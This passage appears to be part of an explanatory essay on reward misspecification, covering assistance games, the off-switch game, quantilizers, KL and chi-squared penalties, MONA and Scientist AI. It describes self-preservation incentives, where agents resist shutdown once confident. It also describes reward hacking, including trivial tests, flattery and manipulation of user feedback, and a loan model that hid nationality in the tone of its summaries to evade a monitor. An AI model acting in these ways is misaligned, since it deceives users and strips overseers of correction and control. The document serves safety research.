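The inference also requires a lot of knowledge. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*'s (2018) formulation, the agent has to know the environment the designer had in mind, which rewards she was choosing from, and how each would have made it behave. The agent also misreads accidental omissions in familiar situations. The designers of the can-collecting robot forgot to penalize a flat battery. If they had watched batteries run flat in the training office and still left the penalty out, the agent would infer that they don't mind flat batteries.

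### Hiding the reward in the person

In an *assistance game*, a person communicates with the agent continually through everything she does, whereas Alice communicates with her robot only once, by writing a reward. The person and the agent are players who share a reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and updates that distribution as it watches her. Much of this work comes from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, which first called the approach cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

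If an agent's reward is the thumbs-up itself, it gains from any method that gets the user to press the button. In an assistance game, the press is only evidence about $\theta$, so an agent that tricks the user into pressing the button learns nothing about whether it helped and has no reason to think it did better. For the same reason, an ideal agent whose goal is to make diamonds wouldn't tape pictures of them over its own camera.

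The best-known result about these games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has three options. It can take an action of value $U$ to a person without waiting for her approval. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know $U$.

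Russell illustrates this with a robot that is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for a traveller. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her, in which case it is worth 30 on average and she agrees. Otherwise she stops the robot, and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In general, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

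$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}$$

For the hotel, this is the smaller of 18 and 8, so the robot gains 8 by leaving the switch alone. The theorem is that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

Waiting benefits the robot only if her decision depends on $U$. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth 5 and booking immediately would be worth 10, so the robot would do better to protect itself. The model also assumes that the delay itself doesn't reduce the booking's value and that the robot moves only once.

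People make mistakes, and these matter more as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. Asking about the hotel is then worth $18(1-e) - 8e$, which is more than 10 as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. Now suppose the robot thinks the booking is worth between −5 and 95. Booking at once is worth 45, and the robot should ask only if she is wrong less than about 0.3% of the time. If the robot is certain about $U$, any chance of a wrong answer makes asking worse than deciding alone. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. Their example of a robot that should ignore the person is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

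Later papers extend the result to other kinds of belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, regardless of how its beliefs and the person's irrationality are distributed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also warns against building AI on models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

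A robot with no idea what people want can't pick anything worth proposing, so designers can't just make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, for a given incentive to wait, the robot loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent has learned enough

An agent that defers to people because it is uncertain about the reward may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky.

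Suppose an agent has two theories of what people want and considers them equally likely. Acting on the right theory is worth 100, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. If people switched the agent off and did the work themselves, it expects the result would be worth 60.

| Option | Value as the agent estimates it |
|---|---|
| Act now on a guess | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Resist, find out which theory is right, then act | 100 |

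The agent lets people switch it off if it has only the first two options, but resists if it also has the third. The off-switch game leaves out the third option because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in that game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

If either theory is right, the agent serves people well by staying on. But if both are wrong, its estimate of 100 is worthless and people badly need the switch. More observation won't help, because it can only shift the agent's confidence from one wrong theory to the other. The agent can also foresee that it will end up confident, which gives it a reason to resist now.

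Russell replies that this can happen only if the agent gave the truth a probability of zero from the start. He says an agent with a broad enough set of theories would keep some doubt, act cautiously and ask permission. Even if its final theory were only close enough to the truth to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, he adds, they would still do far better than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops looking for evidence when it expects to find nothing more useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people now know how to state would lead the agent to settle on values far from human ones, and that the agent wouldn't let anyone correct a mistake in the rule.

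According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. That seems right, so the objection limits the theorem's use without refuting it. An off switch is most valuable when designers have made a mistake they don't know about, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in how the agent learns from people. Also, Russell's 99.9% refers to the benefit people receive. A theory can describe what people want almost correctly and still lose most of that benefit, as when the website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example ignored two of four attributes.

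Such mistakes are easy to make because people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. The writer of Astral Codex Ten rewrote an article of his several times, and a learner that took all behaviour as a sign of preference might conclude that he enjoys deleting paragraphs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that in an assistance game, what the robot should infer from one action depends on the person's entire policy. For example, silence means approval only if the person would have objected to something they disliked.

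### Larger assistance games

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans the person is following. Both players receive +1 for each correct block change and −1 for each incorrect one.

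PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed here. Early in training, almost every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building. Their algorithm learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for good moves, much as AlphaZero does in Go.

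The assistant also needs a model of how people build. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions and trained a network to imitate them. On its own, this network built too slowly, while models that maximized reward built much faster than any person. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to real players. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

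In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game repeated for $T$ rounds, in which an assistant helps a person whose wants can change each round. Her actions earn reward and are also the assistant's only evidence of what she wants. They give the first efficient algorithms proven to earn the pair, in the long run, at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same. This limit describes the worst case,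 and particular games can go much better.

In conversation, nobody can list the possible goals in advance. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate goals in plain words as the conversation goes on. The model ranks these goals by using simulated users to judge how well each one explains what the real user has said. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when an assistant should ask a question. To make its tests more realistic, the paper gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the test.

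Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots this way. Each conversation would have a hidden task description. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low reward from the judge, and one that asked a good question would do better later in the conversation.

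But using a judge to grade the assistant reintroduces an external proxy. In theory, the assistant's success depends on what the person wants, but during training somebody has to supply a $\theta$ to represent this and compute the score from it. In Minecraft, $\theta$ is a list of blocks, which a program can check exactly. For a request like "help me decide whether to change jobs", the judge's opinion is only an approximation, and training would reinforce whatever satisfied the judge.

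### Rewards from measurements, steered by users

In the 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and Silver, who led the paper "Reward is enough", object that raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. They propose that agents learn instead from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A neural network would combine many such measurements into one reward, and the user's feedback would adjust how it combines them.

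For example, a user who asks to get fitter might start with an agent rewarded for her daily steps. When she complains that she is exhausted, the network gives less weight to steps and more to sleep. Each measurement is a crude proxy, but the user can correct their weights as she sees the results, which the designers of a fixed reward can't do.

In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI may have more in common with game-playing reinforcement learners than with language models, but strongly disagrees that they know, even in outline, how to make it follow commands or care about people. If the user's feedback helps determine the reward, an agent can score higher by pressuring her into giving good feedback or by exploiting how the system records it, so her ability to correct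 the reward protects her only while the agent can't control the feedback she gives.

A commenter on the post replies that the agent might acquire decent values early in training, while it is still too weak to force anyone and its attempts at manipulation get bad feedback. This relies on the agent learning to want something other than the feedback itself, as Turner's robot did with its trash. It also relies on users noticing manipulation, but the users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up for flattery evidently liked it. Byrnes's objection doesn't establish that such an agent would turn on its user, but nothing in the proposal would prevent it.

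### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

An agent can also use doubt about its reward more simply, without modeling the person, by giving less weight to rewards that look unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward's weight as two kinds of disagreement increase. The first is disagreement among several networks that each estimate the return from an action, which suggests that the agent has little experience with that action. The second is disagreement among the annotators who score the action, which suggests that people aren't sure what they want.

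Suppose, as a simplified version, that the agent divides the average of three estimates by one plus their standard deviation:

| Action | Three estimates | Average | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar shortcut | 9, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary work | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flattering the user | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

The discount puts ordinary work well ahead of the shortcut, which would otherwise look better. In tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, and almost no safety violations even when the annotations were very noisy. The annotators were simulated, so these results don't show how well disagreement among real people would serve as a warning.

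The method assumes that the error in the reward is small wherever the networks and the annotators agree. That assumption fails in the third row of the table. If every annotator likes flattery, the method detects no disagreement, and the agent can flatter without penalty. The method also reduces the reward for honest answers that divide opinion.

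## Limiting how reward is pursued

Rewards learned from people are still proxies, so an agent that maximizes one hard enough can go wrong. Designers can also accept an imperfect reward and restrain how the agent pursues it. The CoastRunners boat would probably have finished its races if its designers had limited it to the ways people commonly play. Other methods stop an agent from planning for later rewards, or replace the agent with a system that only makes predictions.

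### Picking at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It needs a distribution over actions that the designers trust, such as how often a careful person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. At $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the person might ever take.

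MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose a careful trader would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, 10 of which would crash the market. If a crash counts as a harm of 1, the trader's expected harm is 0.001. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ draws from the 1,000 most profitable plans. In the worst case, these include all 10 harmful plans, and the expected harm is 10/1,000 = 0.01. A maximizer always takes the most profitable plan, so a crash is certain if that plan is harmful.

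The general bound follows in two lines. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, $Q_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a) \ge 0$ its harm. Discarding everything outside the top fraction $q$ makes the remaining actions at most $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

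$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.1$ and a base harm of 0.001, the expected harm is at most 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how the proxy is wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random draw is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

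Taylor also proved that no other strategy earns more proxy reward under the same limit on harm. If a strategy makes some action 50 times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all of the harm could come from that action, which would make the expected harm 50 times as high. Among strategies that never exceed a factor of 10, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring actions.

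Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property, since taking the best of $n$ answers makes any one answer at most $n$ times as likely. In the earlier example, the base policy chose the disastrous action once in 10,000 times, so the action remained rare when the agent considered only 100 samples.

### When the bound helps

The bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse than its score. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good but only slightly bad, either full optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee than quantilization. Suppose one action in 1,000 brings a benefit of 1,000 that the proxy ignores. An imitator gets 1 from it on average, but a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions by proxy score gets nothing from that action if it ranks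 lower. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged hopper got its proxy reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games, and they beat the ordinary learner on the true reward in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was much better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three in which the theory gave the quantilizers a guarantee. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

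The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step. Suppose an attack takes three unusual steps, each of which a trusted person would take 10% of the time, so that the person completes it with probability 0.001. If each step is in the top tenth by proxy reward, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes all three every time. Its expected harm is 1, which is what the bound allows, because the factor of 10 has applied three times:

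$$\left(\frac{1}{0.1}\right)^3 \times 0.001 = 1$$

To keep the overall factor at 10 over 100 steps, a designer could allow a factor of only about 1.023 per step. The agent would then discard little more than the worst 2% of actions at each step, so it would hardly differ from an imitator. Alternatively, the agent could draw whole plans from the trusted distribution and choose from the best tenth. The original bound would then hold for the whole plan, but the agent could do only about as well as the person does in their better attempts. This could seriously restrict a coding agent that runs dozens of commands.

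*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A person's behaviour includes mistakes, and a model of that behaviour adds more. An author at Forethought, replying to comments on its newsletter, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models use a softer restraint. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model, $\pi$, moves away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning:

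$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $R(y)$ its proxy reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero:

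$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, so an answer that the reference policy would never give stays impossible.

Suppose the reference policy hacks the tests once in 1,000 attempts, and a hack scores 1 more than honest work.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Chance of hacking under the best policy |
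|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would hack at most 1% of the time however high the hack scored, because it uses the reward only to rank actions. The KL penalty doesn't limit the chance of hacking in this way. If the hack scored 10 more than honest work, even $\beta = 1$ would give a 96% chance of hacking. So designers have to choose $\beta$ without knowing how high the worst hack will score.

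### Why an imitative reference can permit bad behaviour

A deeper problem is that developers want the agent to act much as a person they trust would, but they can only keep it close to a model that predicts what such people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the model's predictions while behaving very differently from the person.

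In the simplest case, only one action matters. A trusted engineer would never delete the backups, but a model of her gives that action a probability of one in 1,000 because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineer.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of an engineer's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation might be that the engineer fixes bugs honestly. Another is that she fixes bugs honestly until a server whose name starts with Z appears, then does whatever maximizes reward. If no such server has appeared yet, both explanations fit all the imitator's data.

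The second explanation takes longer to write down. If it takes 20 more bits, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the server and then maximizes reward therefore has a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The agent incurs this divergence only once, because its behaviour after the switch is evidence for the second explanation, and the imitator comes to predict more of the same.

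In general, for any event $E$ that has never happened before, there is a policy that gets almost the maximum reward after $E$ and whose divergence from the imitator $\xi$, in bits, is at most about

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the agent's goal, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term is the length of the shortest program for the product of $v$, the reward level the policy aims for, and the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far. A goal of adding up rewards has a very short description, so if the event is also simple, the penalty can be small even for behaviour that no person would show.

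More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of driverless cars have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent plays a teacher in a chat and gets reward when a simulated student's replies sound positive. Mixtral plays the student and is also the reference policy. The agent's total divergence from that policy over the 256-token chat can't exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats. They chose a hard limit because a fixed penalty per token had failed. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the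 agent from learning anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

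With a divergence budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent while the student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior diverged more from that of real people than from that of the model of them. Silence was at least as frequent in longer chats with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per token offers little reassurance.

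The experiment confirms that an agent can switch an imitative model to a simple behaviour that people rarely show, with only a small KL divergence. The theorem also needs near-maximal reward to be simple to describe, and the experiment doesn't confirm this, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. The ideal imitator is also far from any real system. For current models, a more ordinary weakness probably matters more. If a reference model already hacks 1% of the time, making it hack every time requires a KL divergence of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. This may partly explain why Olmo 32B still learned to hack under a fairly strong penalty.

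Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic reference policy, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the policy uses 0.6 and 0.3 and asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases. If one of the plausible models is right, an agent that stays close to this policy is at least as close to the person's behavior. So if the person would never delete the backups, the agent won't either. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy, or a good approximation to it, for a large model.

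### Penalizing where the agent ends up

The usual penalty compares the actions two policies take in a given situation, and small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent whose proxy reward includes the price of insulin might give slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. The two policies' actions are nearly the same, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

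*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, therefore penalizes differences in the occupancy measure, which covers the states a policy visits as well as its actions. The paper's definition of reward hacking, which appeared earlier, requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If that correlation is $r > 0$, the paper proves that, for any policy that visits only places the reference policy sometimes visits,

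$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\eta^\pi\|\eta^{\pi_0})}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward $R$ over the reference policy. On the right, the first term is the gain in the proxy $\tilde R$, and the second is a penalty that grows as the new policy's visits differ more from the reference policy's. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\eta^\pi/\eta^{\pi_0} - 1$ over the new policy's visits.

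Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the agent has raised its proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 25, the bound is −0.2, so the true reward might have fallen.

The chi-squared divergence penalises increases in rare behaviour much more severely than the KL divergence does. If an agent raises an action's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.04 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1. If it raises the frequency to 10%, the values are about 0.6 and 100.

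The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in simulations where optimizing the proxy normally leads to reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed, and without a penalty some cars learn to block the on-ramps, which lets motorway traffic move freely. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

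| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The penalty on visits performed best in all four. In the glucose simulation, most of the improvement came from comparing visits rather than from changing the divergence, since a chi-squared penalty on actions (−74.8) did no better than the KL penalty.

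The method is harder to use than these results suggest. The table gives each method its best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward would have less need for a proxy. The theory suggests a strength of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but $r$ also depends on the true reward. An agent can't compute its occupancy measure directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and used its output as an estimate.

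For a chatbot that gets one reward per answer, penalizing the situations a policy visits is the same as penalizing its actions. In a test of this setting with a learned reward model, a chi-squared penalty scored only slightly higher than a KL penalty, 16.94 against 16.81. Penalties on visits and actions differ for agents that use tools over many steps, where one unusual command can lead to a situation the reference policy never reaches.

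### Short-sighted training with approval

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses scepticism about making agents optimize less in general, because this limits good plans as much as bad ones. It favours limiting how far ahead training makes an agent plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, presents a method for this, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

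In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, the action $a_i$ that the agent takes in state $s_i$ gets credit only for its own step:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer forecasts this without seeing what happens next, so the agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

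Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests for the leap-year function and then writes the function. A checker checks whether the tests are correct, but not how many cases they cover, and the function's score is the share of those tests it passes.

| Tests the agent writes | Test score | Later score for the function | Ordinary credit for writing the tests | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
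| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it is easy to write code that passes them. MONA removes this advantage, so thorough tests win if the overseer gives them even slightly more approval. Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this task with a Gemini model. When asked to sort a list, the agent from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

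In their loan experiment, a model first summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only its summary. It gets +1 if its decision matches the recorded decision and −1 if not. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow predicts the recorded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can average 1. A monitor penalizes any summary that mentions or hints at nationality.

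The model trained the ordinary way scored well above what is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, who were always accepted in the records, than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

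MONA removes the incentive for hacks in which one step prepares a payoff at a later one, such as writing easy tests, passing a hidden message to oneself, or blocking a camera before doing what it would have recorded. Current-reward-function optimization is narrower, removing only the incentive to change the reward function. In a small grid world, MONA retrained an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

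This approach doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. The agent could still hard-code the expected test results into its function, or flatter a user in one reply. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. Designers can make each step smaller and easier to judge, but that leaves more steps for the overseer to judge. The forecasts also have to be independent of real outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary, the hidden messages came back.

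In the loan task, MONA gives up as much as 0.6 of the measured reward, all of which depended on using nationality. In other tasks, it could give up good actions that the overseer fails to recognize. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory, MONA learns an optimal policy if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and a policy at least as good as an expert's if the forecasts correctly predict how well the expert would do if they took over after each action. How much MONA would lose on real coding work is unknown.

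Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice looks less sound after agents spent days in July 2026 trying to get past an imagined check. MONA removes a training incentive, but it might not have stopped them, because a model can still plan ahead for reasons it learned elsewhere.

### A predictor with no reward to pursue

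*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. This system would explain and predict but have no goals in the world, and its training objective would not depend on anything it does to the world.

A predictor can learn from a fixed set of observations and be scored on how much probability it gave to what happened. With a logarithmic score, accurate probabilities get the highest average. If an event happens 70% of the time, a predictor that says 70% averages $0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3 = -0.61$, while one that says 90% averages −0.76. Like a reward, this score is a single number from outside the system, but the predictor can't raise it by changing the world, because the observations are fixed.

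This protection weakens if training uses events that happen after people have read the predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. A system that learned from such cases could improve its score by making self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer. They present these measures as ways to reduce, but not necessarily eliminate, the risk that agency emerges.

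Such a system could suggest explanations for experimental results and estimate how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a research tool for building more capable AI safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. It could also screen other systems' actions by estimating the chance that each would do harm and blocking those above a threshold. The threshold would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause such harm about once every 100 days.

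The main objection is that people will still want agents. A predictor can estimate the chance that a patch fixes the leap-year bug, but somebody still has to write the patch, install it and deal with what breaks. A short program could generate patches, use the predictor to find the one most likely to succeed, and install it. The program and predictor together are an agent, whose proxy reward is whatever the predictor is used to estimate. If that is the chance of passing the tests, a patch that looks up the expected outputs in a table would score very well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such agents.

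The predictor can still be useful. An accurate forecast of harm would help anyone who deploys an agent, and a predictor that didn't learn from the agent's reward wouldn't be trained to help the agent succeed. But if developers train the agent to pass the predictor's screening, the agent will learn to exploit the predictor's errors, as it would with any other grader.

### The methods compared

None of these methods requires a correct reward, but each depends on designers getting something else right. Inoculation prompting isn't in the table because it limits what else a model learns when it learns a hack, not how the model pursues reward.

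| Method | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution that rarely does harm, and omissions from the proxy that only make actions worse | How to train one, and how to keep the bound useful over many steps |
| KL penalty on actions | A reference policy that gives bad actions very low probability, and a suitable penalty strength | Hacks with very high scores, simple behaviour that an imitator can't rule out, and small changes that add up |
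| Chi-squared penalty on visits | A proxy that correlates with the true reward wherever the reference policy goes | How to estimate the correlation and the visits without knowing the true reward |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step and doesn't use its real outcome | Hacks within one step, deception of the overseer, and good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
| Scientist AI | Training that gives the predictor no influence over what it predicts | Whether goals emerge anyway, and what happens when people turn it into an agent |
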